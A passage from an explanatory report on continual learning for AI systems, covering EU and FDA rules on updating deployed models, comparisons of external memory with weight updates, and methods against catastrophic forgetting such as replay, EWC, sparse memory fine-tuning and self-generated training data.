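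According to *Article 43*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The law therefore doesn't require frozen weights, but it gives the provider a reason to decide beforehand how the system may change. By CERRE's reading, the learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

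One of CERRE's examples is a retailer whose software ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, its accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. The update can probably go ahead without a new assessment if the provider planned for such retraining and tested its effects. But if the retailer starts using the software to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, those changes are likely to be substantial unless the original assessment covered them.

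The outcome is less clear when the vendor replaces the product's language model with a newer version, and it depends on how broadly the provider defined the original assessment. A provider that plans for many changes has more work at the start and less later. CERRE wants official guidance that lists which changes qualify and which don't. The EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines when CERRE's report came out in June 2026. Companies that would have to follow the rules, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series that includes the report, though the report's author takes sole responsibility for its conclusions.

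Under Article 15, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, aai-institute's online guide to the Act's requirements, applies this to hiring. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally qualified, but the software shortlists 50% of one and 40% of the other. If it then trains on its own shortlists as a record of who was suitable, it may favour the first group even more.

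Freezing the weights does not remove this risk, because the developer could train the next release on the same shortlists. But it gives the developer a chance to examine the data before the new bias reaches any applicants. The European Commission's *Recital 155* explains that the Act also requires providers to monitor their systems in use, partly so that they can deal quickly with risks from systems that continue to learn.

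The high-risk requirements, including Article 15, do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from the general starting date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

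The same regulation gives a grace period to systems that reach the market before a cut-off date. The provider can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This rewards providers for leaving an old system unchanged, even when an update would make it safer.

Most of these rules do not cover an ordinary chatbot. As CERRE points out, it has no high-risk purpose and no initial assessment to compare a later version with. A company that builds a recruiting tool on top of the chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must have it assessed.

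### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer get permission for planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA had already accepted such a plan in February 2020, when it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

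The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain, and the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, goes through the process:

1. The manufacturer describes each planned change. It specifies whether software or staff will carry out the change, and whether every device will get the same update or some will adapt to local conditions.
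2. It writes a protocol for each change, which covers how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and distribute the update. The protocol also sets the results that the update has to achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. If it accepts the plan, the authorisation letter gives the plan's title and version number. If problems with the plan remain, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA may still authorise the device.
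5. When the manufacturer later makes a change, it checks that the plan includes the change and that the update followed the protocol and met its targets. If so, it documents the update and releases it without another application. If not, it will usually need a new application.
6. It tells users what has changed, for example through new instructions or a version history.

The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to work faster, as long as its accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. The retrained model processes images 20% faster and is as accurate as before, so the manufacturer can release it. The manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't mention the dose, and changing it could affect safety, so this needs a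 new application.

The risk assessment compares each updated device with the version that has none of the planned changes, rather than with the previous update. This prevents small losses from adding up. If a device finds 95% of cancers and each update may lose half a percentage point compared with the one before, twenty updates could bring it down to 85%. Comparing every update with the original limits the total loss to half a point.

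The FDA's guidance also covers what it calls continuous learning, in which software changes the model automatically. It advises manufacturers to limit the range of automatic updates. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that the August 2025 edition also allows plans to cover automatic updates, including those for a single hospital or patient.

In November 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen told an advisory committee that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive. The FDA had by then authorised a number of devices with change control plans, including Caption Guidance, but her statement implies that none of them learned continuously in use. That was almost two years ago, and the FDA may have authorised an adaptive device since.

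### A test of the model is not a test of the system

The main reply to the case for frozen weights is that they are only one part of what determines behavior. In a test, the model usually starts with an empty memory, s₀, so the tester samples replies from

p(y | θ, x, s₀)

After a year of use, the customer gets replies from

p(y | θ, x, sₜ)

where sₜ contains everything the system has saved since. The weights θ are the same in both cases, but the replies can be very different.

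Ding and colleagues argue that designers still reason about safety as though each task were separate. If an agent forgets everything between tasks, a designer only has to check that the current prompt is clean and that the agent has permission for its current actions. If the agent keeps state, the designer also has to consider what it has kept from earlier tasks. For example, a saved login can keep working long after the user meant it to expire, and a months-old summary can override new evidence because the search ranks it higher.

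An operator can also change a frozen model's behavior by rewriting its instructions, giving it new tools or altering its safety filters. CERRE says all of these changes could affect a high-risk system's compliance. In its recruitment example, a retailer lowers the score applicants need to be shortlisted, which may change the system's risks even though the code and training data have not changed.

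A system can become less safe even when no part of it has changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI tool estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another watches for deterioration afterwards. The monitoring tool sets tighter alarm limits for patients whom the risk tool rates as high-risk. The risk tool's maker then retrains it on newer data, under a plan declared in advance, and the tool becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the monitoring tool's maker tested it with the old scores. A patient whom the old version would have rated as high-risk may now get a lower rating and looser alarm limits, and the monitoring tool may perform worse although its own weights and software are the same.

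The reply shows that freezing the weights is not enough, but freezing them still makes errors easier to trace. With fixed weights, an investigator can run a failed request with and without the saved memory. If the error disappears without the memory, she knows to look there. If the weights have changed too, she has to separate two possible causes. The saved notes are also text, so she can read them and compare them with last month's version.

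Recording versions of the whole system, including its instructions, tools and memory, makes failures easier to reproduce. Testing still can't be complete, because even 20 notes in an agent's memory, each present or absent, have more than a million combinations, and real systems may have thousands of notes.

Recovery is also less developed for memory than for weights. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents that keep state and found that storing and retrieving that state gets more attention than governing or repairing it. They call rollback, the ability to undo a change and its effects, the rarest capability.

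### Frequent releases and continuous learning

A company could keep its weights fixed between releases and still release a new version every night. It would test the new weights before anyone relied on them, record them as a separate version, and keep the ability to restore the old ones. In continuous learning as its critics imagine it, by contrast, the model starts using each change immediately.

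| How the system changes | Tested before use? | Recorded version? | Way back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model every few months | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the provider keeps the old model available |
| New adapter every night, released only if it passes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by loading an earlier adapter |
| Weights that change after each conversation and are never reset | No | Only if the operator saves copies | Only to a saved copy |
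| Weights that change while reading a text and then reset | The starting weights and update rule, yes | Yes | Automatic, at the end of the text |
| Notes that an agent writes for itself | Usually not | Only if the software keeps a history | Only if the software keeps a history |

Some proposals in the table fit this view even though they change a model's weights in use. If a model trains on a text while reading it and then resets, a tester can evaluate the starting weights and the update rule together and later replay any failure. Such a model fits this view better than a frozen model whose notes build up unchecked. The overnight adapter training that some advocates of weight updates recommend also fits, provided that each adapter has to pass its tests.

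By the FDA's definition, however, a process that retrains, tests and installs a model without human involvement is continuous learning, even if it keeps every version. Human review can catch problems that the designers of an automatic test didn't think to check for.

Frequent releases give harmful updates more chances to pass even good tests. Suppose one update in ten is harmful and the tests catch 95% of the harmful ones. One update in 200 will be harmful and pass. A company that releases four times a year would release one of these about every 50 years, while a company that releases daily would do so about every seven months. Each daily update is smaller and may be less likely to do harm, but the tests need to become stricter as releases become more frequent. They also need to be fast, since a company whose safety evaluation takes two weeks can't finish it before releasing a nightly update.

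Going back to an earlier version may not undo everything either. If an operator restores last week's weights, the notes that the faulty version wrote and the emails it sent will remain. In the hospital, other tools may already have adjusted to the new risk scores, so returning to the old ones would disrupt them again. An operator that wants to be able to reverse a release properly has to save the system's memory from before the release along with the weights, and restoring that memory would also erase anything useful the system had recorded since.

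## Does external memory produce the same competence as learning?

Good notes and retraining can both lead a model to the right answer on a task it has seen before. The first two views differ on whether a model that reads about its experience handles unfamiliar cases as well as one trained on that experience. Few experiments have given both kinds of system the same experience.

### Eight methods under one protocol

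The broadest comparison so far is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), by researchers from UC Berkeley, the investment firm Capital Fund Management, and elsewhere. It treats continual learning as growing more competent while the world changes. The change can be in space, when the model is used in a new domain, such as biology after finance, or in time, when the job stays the same but facts or conditions drift.

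In most of the tests, every method started from the same model, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and went through several stages in a fixed order. After each stage the researchers tested it on all of them, including those still to come. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on stage j after training on stage i, with R(0, j) for the untrained model and K for the number of stages. Then

backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k), over every stage k but the last

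forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k), over every stage k but the first

Suppose a model scores 70% on finance right after practising it and 45% after a later biology stage. Finance then contributes −25 points to backward transfer, and the negative value indicates forgetting. Forward transfer is positive when earlier practice helps with a stage the model hasn't practised yet, so it comes closer than backward transfer to measuring general skill.

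The study compared four families of methods:

- **Prompt optimisation.** GEPA and ACE leave the weights alone and rewrite the model's instructions.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** SFT trains the weights on correct answers. SDFT, a form of self-distillation, also pulls the model towards its own earlier outputs.
- **Reinforcement learning.** With GRPO, the model tries each question several times and training strengthens the attempts that beat the group's average. SDPO trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones.
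- **Context compression.** Cartridges trains a small KV cache that stands in for a long text. In-place TTT changes some weights while the model reads an input, then resets them.

### How GEPA and ACE rewrite prompts

GEPA starts with a short prompt and tries it on a few training tasks. It then shows a language model the record of each attempt, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and asks for a better prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. The next rewrite starts from a prompt that is the best in the pool on at least one task, which stops the search from settling too early on a single approach. In one case, a one-line instruction to write a search query grew into a page of advice. For example, the new prompt included advice to search for the wider region if the question is about that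 region and the first document gives the population of a small parish.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares its method, which rewrites a model's prompt, with GRPO, which updates the model's weights. On six benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA averaged 54.9%, GRPO 48.9% and the unmodified model 45.2%. Both methods used the same training data. GRPO made 24,000 attempts per benchmark and GEPA an average of about 3,900, but GEPA used written feedback while GRPO received only a score. GEPA's biggest lead was on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles (62.3% against 43.3%). GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics (38.0% against 32.0%). Each benchmark had its own prompt, so these results don't show what happens when the subject changes.

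Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed ACE, the method in *Agentic Context Engineering*, to prevent a failure they call context collapse. In one case, a model that rewrote all its notes at every step cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached with no notes. ACE instead keeps a playbook of separate items, each with counts of how often it helped or misled. The model attempts a task, reviews the attempt, and writes any lessons as new items. Ordinary software then merges them into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so a single bad rewrite can't erase everything. Zhang and colleagues report that ACE outperformed other methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

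### Results over several stages

The July study tested these methods on three kinds of change. The first was new domains, which were tool use, financial questions and biology, each with 500 training examples. The second was changed facts, taken from monthly copies of Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. In the third test, the model read companies' annual filings from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days.

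| Family | New domains | Changed facts (score from 0 to 1) | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology | GEPA scored highest, at 0.24, but fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on unchanged facts | GEPA and ACE both did poorly on later years |
| Supervised fine-tuning | SDFT finished at or above its starting score on all three | SDFT fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts | SDFT reached about 62% on later years; SFT stayed near chance |
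| Reinforcement learning | SDPO finished above its starting scores on finance and biology | GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model | GRPO lost accuracy; SDPO held up on later years |
| Context compression | Flat or declining | Close to the untrained model | Cartridges stayed at 55–58%; In-place TTT averaged 46.9% |

GEPA's collapse after the finance stage is weak evidence against external memory because the test made it likely. Each stage rewrote the same prompt, so biology instructions displaced the finance ones. A real system could keep each subject's instructions in a separate file and load the right one, just as it could keep a separate adapter for each subject. The scoring also gave zero to any answer in the wrong format, and the two subjects required different formats. GEPA did not change the weights, so the model kept all its original abilities. SDFT's result is still useful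 because one set of weights handled all three subjects without anyone having to choose a file.

The results on changed facts are weaker than they look. Many of the Wikipedia edits only changed formatting, so the researchers repeated the test with a cleaned set of facts and gave partial credit for near misses. In the repeat test, SFT and SDFT neither learned the changed facts nor damaged the unchanged ones. SDPO and GRPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Most of the damage to old knowledge in the original test had come from the data, and even the best weight updates taught the model little. None of the eight methods looked up the current article, which is how most companies would handle a changed fact.

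The share-price result is the study's best evidence that weights can absorb a weak pattern that is hard to put into words. But by the end of the sequence, 2020 was the only later year left to test on, and it had 50 test filings. Random guessing would score 62% or better about 6% of the time, and the researchers were comparing eight methods, which raises the odds that at least one would score that well by chance.

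A fourth test used chains of tasks in web apps. In Gmail, for example, an agent creates a label, renames it and applies it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model failed every chain longer than one step, but it completed 40.0% of the three-step chains after being fine-tuned on a larger model's successful runs. These results don't show which method is better, because the models differ in size and the fine-tuning used 1,360 successful three-step runs, while ACE learned from about 30 chains and had no separate test set.

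In the first three tests, all the methods used the same model and roughly the same data. The four weight-training methods also used the same number of examples and passes. Their computing is harder to match with GEPA's and ACE's, because the researchers ran those two through paid online services. According to the study, the ranking of methods might also differ with larger models or models that reason before answering. Larger models could favour prompts, since they have made much better use of notes and memory tools in other experiments.

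### Retrieval, examples and fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues review three earlier comparisons. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) gave a model a few examples, either in its context or as fine-tuning data, and found that both generalised about equally well to unfamiliar data. Ovadia and colleagues (2024) found retrieval particularly effective for adding facts, while fine-tuning needed the right training objective. Yang and colleagues (2026) found that retrieval helped considerably with multi-step questions about recent information, but supervised fine-tuning had the highest accuracy overall.

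Xu and colleagues describe only the 2023 study as matched for both data and model, and they describe none of the three studies as matched for compute. The 2023 result is evidence against the idea that training a model on an example always teaches it more than having it read the example. But that study used only a few examples, which fit easily in a context window, whereas the case for changing the weights is about much longer experience.

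### Storing reflections in weights

Xu and colleagues give more weight to a comparison in *ParamMem* by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose agent builds on Reflexion. Yao and colleagues noticed that an agent's critiques of its own failures tend to be repetitive, and that agents with more varied critiques solve more problems. They therefore fine-tuned a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B with an adapter, to list likely mistakes for a new problem or, when a question combines several facts, to break it into parts. The agent receives this output as text in its prompt, and its own weights don't change.

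The main rival was DoT-bank, which retrieves the agent's solutions to similar problems. Both agents below also used Llama-3.1-8B.

| Memory | HumanEval (programming) | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 57.7% |
| DoT-bank | 79.6% | 72.0% |
| ParamMem, trained on GPT-4o-mini's output | 82.9% | 78.3% |
| ParamMem, trained on Llama's own output | 78.1% | 76.3% |
| Retrieval and ParamMem, trained on Llama's own output | 86.6% | 83.3% |

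The third row's comparison isn't like for like. ParamMem learned from the work of a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, on about 8,000 extra programming problems or on thousands of questions from HotpotQA's own training set. It also used about two-thirds more prompt tokens than DoT-bank on HotpotQA. When Llama wrote the training material itself, ParamMem kept its lead on HotpotQA but fell slightly behind on programming. On mathematics, retrieval beat ParamMem 73.0% to 68.0%, even when ParamMem used GPT-4o-mini's material.

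Xu and colleagues also cite ParamMem as evidence of a lead that grows on unfamiliar types of question, but its results compare benchmarks and models, not familiar and unfamiliar question types. Its clearest finding is that the two kinds of memory work better together. Even the trained part is closer to giving the agent advice than to training it, because the agent is unchanged once the advice text is removed.

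*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) trained weights and prompts together. On 221 hard fact-checking problems, a model trained only with reinforcement learning scored 16.4%. Optimizing its prompt afterwards with GEPA raised the score to 19.3%, and alternating between GEPA and weight training raised it to 21.2%. The last gain is tentative because it amounts to about four problems. With a prompt written for the original model, the jointly trained weights scored only 17.9%. Notes developed alongside one set of weights may lose some of the portability that supporters of external memory value.

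### Why recall tests can't settle the question

Recall tests such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure whether a system can recover a fact from an earlier conversation, as Tablan and colleagues also point out. A system that looks the fact up scores the same as one that has learned it. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) adds that earlier memory benchmarks test abilities such as retrieval and fact revision separately, without showing how an agent combines them over many exchanges. In the hospital example for Xu and colleagues' theorem, a recall test would cover only the drug pairs already in the store, while the dispute is about the pairs that are not in it.

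Xu and colleagues propose a test they call compositional generalisation over time. An agent works in one field for many sessions and encounters each concept separately. The testers then ask questions that combine two or more concepts in new ways. For example, a freight company's agent might learn in March how to declare lithium batteries and in May how to book refrigerated containers. In June, a customer asks to ship batteries in a refrigerated container, and the rules for one affect what is allowed for the other.

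Four versions of the agent, all built on the same model, would take the test. One retrieves records of its past sessions, another retrieves rules summarised from those records, a third has trained on its experience, and the last combines retrieval with training. Each answers both with its notes and without the relevant ones. The testers also keep the number of examples, computing, tokens, response time and storage equal across the four versions.

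The half without notes repeats the withholding test and mainly checks whether training produced a rule that the model can use unaided. The scores with notes are more useful for deciding which system a company should use.

The test also doesn't match the theorem. In the theorem, the trained learner studies worked examples of combinations and finds the rule behind them, but in the proposed test it would see each concept only on its own. It could fail because it had never seen how the concepts combine, and that failure wouldn't count against the theorem. A fairer version would give all four agents the same few worked combinations and then test them on others.

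### Do current agents improve with experience?

The benchmark *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) measures improvement on professional work. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 jobs and have five levels each. The researchers tested 17 combinations of frontier models and agent software. Feedback and revision raised the share of work completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%). The typical improvement is small, and part of it may come from correcting the current work rather than applying a lesson to the next level.

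*Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026) compares memory systems on models including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. One system keeps the whole conversation, another has the model update a notepad at every turn, and a third uses Mem0, a memory product that extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant. The paper averages five runs of each task, sometimes changing the order of the task's parts, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky order.

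The benchmark tests models through their providers' ordinary interfaces, so the weights stay fixed. It can therefore compare different kinds of notes with each other, but not with training. Outsiders usually can't retrain the strongest models freely, which helps explain why the closest comparisons between notes and training use models of about 8 billion parameters.

### Which information belongs where

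The evidence favours external memory most clearly for facts that change. Retrieval did well at adding facts in Ovadia and colleagues' study, while the best weight updates in the cleaned Wikipedia test raised the score by only about 0.05. Yang and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume this always holds.

The argument for keeping personal details in external memory is that users can easily inspect and delete notes. None of these experiments compared storing a user's details in notes with training them into the weights.

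A model can follow a procedure from external memory or learn it through training. ACE's playbook and the lessons saved by Tablan and colleagues' agents helped frozen models with recurring tasks. Fine-tuning made a larger difference to the small model in the Gmail test, which had almost never succeeded before training. It makes sense to write a procedure down first and train on it only if the model still can't carry it out reliably.

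New skills are the hardest to assign to either weights or external memory. SDFT's steady results across three subjects and GRPO's lead in competition mathematics favour changing the weights. GEPA's lead on HotpotQA suggests that some apparent gaps in skill come from missing instructions, which a better prompt can supply. The highest scores in both *ParamMem* and *Learning, Fast and Slow* came from combining training with text in the prompt, so the evidence favours using both for new skills.

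## Can weights be updated without losing what they already hold?

Training a new skill into a model's weights can make the model worse at things it could already do. Researchers call an abrupt loss of earlier learning "catastrophic forgetting."

### How new training erases old learning

Suppose a courier company has a tiny network that predicts how many days a parcel will take to arrive. The network has three weights, one each for international, heavy and refrigerated parcels, and predicts by adding up the ones that apply. The company trained it on heavy international parcels, which take two days, and the weights came out as 1, 1 and 0. Now the network has to learn that refrigerated international parcels take three days.

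The network predicts 1 + 0 = 1 day for the new case, which is two days short. The international and refrigerated weights affect this error equally, so gradient descent raises each of them by 1, and the weights become 2, 1 and 1. The prediction for refrigerated parcels is now correct, but the network also predicts three days for heavy international parcels, which still take two. The loss measured only the error on refrigerated parcels, so gradient descent did not account for the new error on heavy ones.

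The network could have handled both cases, since weights of 1, 1 and 2 would have given the right answer for each. It forgot because it learned the cases one after the other. In a language model, many tasks rely on the same weights, so training on one subject can disturb others that seem unrelated.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that training a neural network on new material can erase what it learned earlier. They trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 3 + 1, until it got them all right. After one round of training on 17 sums involving two, it could no longer answer the old ones correctly. In a second experiment, they used a task in which people who study a new list still remember about half of the old one. The network retained almost none of the old list, although it could learn both lists when trained on them together. Changing the network's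 size, its learning rate or the number of frozen weights didn't solve the problem.

Transformer reports that forgetting is just as hard to avoid in modern language models, and that larger ones may even forget more.

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can lose plasticity, which means it gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in 2024 that this happens to ordinary networks over a long series of image tasks. Researchers can detect forgetting by retesting a network on old tasks, and loss of plasticity by checking whether it learns a new task as well as a fresh network does. Preventing one problem can make the other worse. For example, freezing every weight prevents forgetting but also stops the network from learning.

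### Replaying old material

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. If the courier company trained on both kinds of parcel together, the weights would settle at about 1.67, 0.33 and 1.33, which give the right answer for both. All three weights would change, but the old prediction would stay intact, because replay protects the network's outputs rather than its weights.

The main drawback of replay is that the old material keeps growing. If a company trained a model every night on that day's records and replayed every earlier day once, over a year it would process 1 + 2 + … + 365 = 66,795 days' worth of records, 183 times as many as without replay. Replaying a small sample takes much less computation but doesn't directly protect whatever the sample leaves out. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) add in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that it is harder to choose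 what to replay because modern models go through several rounds of training, such as for general knowledge and for following instructions.

The old data is sometimes unavailable. A company that adapts another developer's open model rarely has the model's original training text, and a hospital may have deleted old patient records. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed pseudo-rehearsal, which uses the network's own outputs in place of the missing data. A recent method by Behrouz and Mirrokni does something similar in its sleep phase, when the model trains on practice examples it has generated.

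### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which DeepMind introduced in 2017, doesn't need to replay anything. It adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value at the end of the old training. Squaring the difference between them penalizes large changes much more than small ones. Fᵢ measures how important the weight was to the old task, and it is large if a small change to the weight would have strongly affected the old answers. It is an estimate of the Fisher information, calculated by averaging the squared gradient of the model's log-probability on old examples. Σ adds up the penalties for all the weights, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The ½ cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating the square.

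Moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.5λ if its F is 100, and 0.005λ if its F is 1. In the courier's network, the international and heavy weights both have an F of 1, because the old prediction used both. The refrigerated weight has an F of 0, so changing it adds no penalty. Training with the penalty leads to weights of 1, 1 and 2, and both predictions are right.

This works because the network has a weight that the old task doesn't use. Suppose the new fact were instead that an ordinary international parcel takes three days. Only the international weight applies, and the old task uses it too. With λ = 1, EWC would set that weight to 2, and both predictions would be wrong by a day. Replay would fit both cases by raising the international weight to 3 and lowering the heavy weight to −1. EWC doesn't find this answer because it penalises each weight separately, without accounting for how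 two large changes would cancel out.

EWC also has to store two extra numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance, which comes to 16 billion numbers for a model with 8 billion weights. As tasks accumulate, more weights become important to at least one of them, so the model has less freedom to learn. Hope also slows some of the changes, by updating its blocks at different rates. Bing Liu told Transformer that this probably just makes the model forget a little less.

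### Adding weights for new knowledge

An adapter leaves the original weights untouched, so removing it restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is in use, it affects every answer, including answers to questions unrelated to its training, so the combined system can still forget. A 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, cited by Lin and colleagues, found that LoRA, a type of adapter, forgot less than full fine-tuning but also learned less.

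A developer can train a separate adapter for each subject, so that training on a new subject can't damage what the model learned about an old one. But the software has to pick the right adapter for each request, which is awkward when a request needs two, such as one about shipping lithium batteries in a refrigerated container. According to Transformer, adapters work for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill.

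Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to solve this with a large pool of small memory slots inside the model, of which each token uses only a few. When the model learns a new fact, training changes only the slots that this fact uses unusually heavily. They call the method sparse memory fine-tuning, and choose the slots with a score that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

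score(i) = (c(i)/Σc) · log((B + 1)/(bᵢ + 1))

The first part is slot i's share of all the slot uses in the current batch of training text. In the second part, B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, in this case 1,000, and bᵢ is how many of those batches use the slot. A slot used in all of them probably does something general, such as handling grammar. Its score is zero, because log(1,001/1,001) = 0, so training does not update it. For a slot used in only nine, the second part is about 4.6.

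They tested this on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, replacing one of its 22 feed-forward layers with a pool of a million slots. The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Each batch contained paraphrases of a single fact, and training changed at most 500 slots at a time. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions it had not just studied, and scored it by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

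| Training method | Fall in F1 on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA adapter | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

These are relative losses, so a score of 20 would fall to about 2, 6 and 18 respectively. The model learned at least as many of the new facts with the sparse method as with the other two. In a second test, the model read 1,824 Wikipedia passages one at a time. Full fine-tuning and LoRA could match the sparse method on questions about the passages, but they still caused much more forgetting.

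The memory pool alone was not enough to prevent forgetting, because the model again forgot a great deal when the researchers trained every slot that a fact used. Part of the sparse method's advantage came from its optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The method did best with a simpler optimiser than the other two methods used, but it still forgot less than they did when all three used the same one.

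The pool holds about a billion numbers, a large addition to a model of this size, and the researchers built it in before pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, a 2026 follow-up, adds such layers to models that are already trained. It again reports minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged the model's mathematical reasoning. Both papers mainly test factual recall, so they provide less evidence about whether the method can teach a complicated skill. It is also unclear how soon the pool would fill up. If every fact took 500 slots of its own, 2,000 facts would fill it. Facts can share slots, but then they may interfere with each other.

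### Training on the model's own answers

How much a model forgets depends on the training text as well as on which weights are updated. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers written by someone else, while on-policy reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on language models and robot-control models. The models learned the new tasks about equally well with either method, but they kept much more of their existing abilities with reinforcement learning.

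Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the model's existing behaviour. Suppose a model attempts a programming problem using method A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only B and C work. An idealised form of reinforcement learning would remove A and keep the other two in proportion, at 75% and 25%. Supervised training on human-written solutions that all used C would push C to 100%. Both models would then solve the problem every time, but the second would have changed more.

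The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change. One form of it is

KL = Σ p_new · log(p_new/p_old)

The divergence adds up how much more or less likely each answer has become. In this example, it is log(2.5) ≈ 0.92 for reinforcement learning and log(10) ≈ 2.30 for supervised training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence on the new task predicted how much the model forgot of the old ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an R² of 0.96, so the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across different kinds of training. This could help a company that has no old data, because it can calculate the divergence from the new task alone and be suspicious of an update that moves the model too far.

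Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers and a model that sometimes succeeds. If the model gets a question right once in a thousand attempts and tries it eight times, it has less than a 1% chance of producing a correct answer to learn from. It would almost never guess a drug code that a hospital invented last week. On-policy training is therefore better suited to improving a skill the model partly has than to adding unfamiliar facts.

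Self-distillation can get around this by giving the model the answer first. In one version, the model answers a question with a worked example in its context, and is then trained to answer the same way without the example. The example supplies the new information, but the wording stays close to what the model would normally write. In the July 2026 comparison, a self-distilled model finished three subjects at or above its starting scores. The model can learn only what it works out from the example, so if it misreads the example, it will learn the mistake.

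### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, an MIT system in which a model generates its own training data. SEAL works in two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", typically a list of the passage's implications, and the system trains an adapter on it. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, which is a form of the withholding test. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits that led to better answers, so the model gradually learns to write more useful training data.

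After this training, the model correctly answered 47.0% of the questions on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages themselves. SEAL's notes also worked better than notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

In a second test, a Llama model with a billion parameters chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it was trained to make them and 0% when it only read the examples. But the test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right training.

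Zweiger and colleagues also applied self-edits in sequence and found that the model did worse on earlier passages as updates accumulated. *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (El Español, 2025) reports their conclusion that self-modification can overwrite valuable knowledge unless something explicitly protects it. SEAL's reward provides no such protection, because a self-edit is rewarded for improving answers about the current passage even if it ruins answers about every earlier one. The researchers could include questions about earlier passages in the reward, but the work required would grow with the number of passages, as it does with replay.

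### Editing weights directly

In November 2026, several news outlets reported that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI had released two months earlier, could repair another language model by editing its weights. The primary source is a 2 November blog post by Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab at MIT, who call the technique weight-space programming. Astra worked out which weights to change and changed them without computing any gradients.

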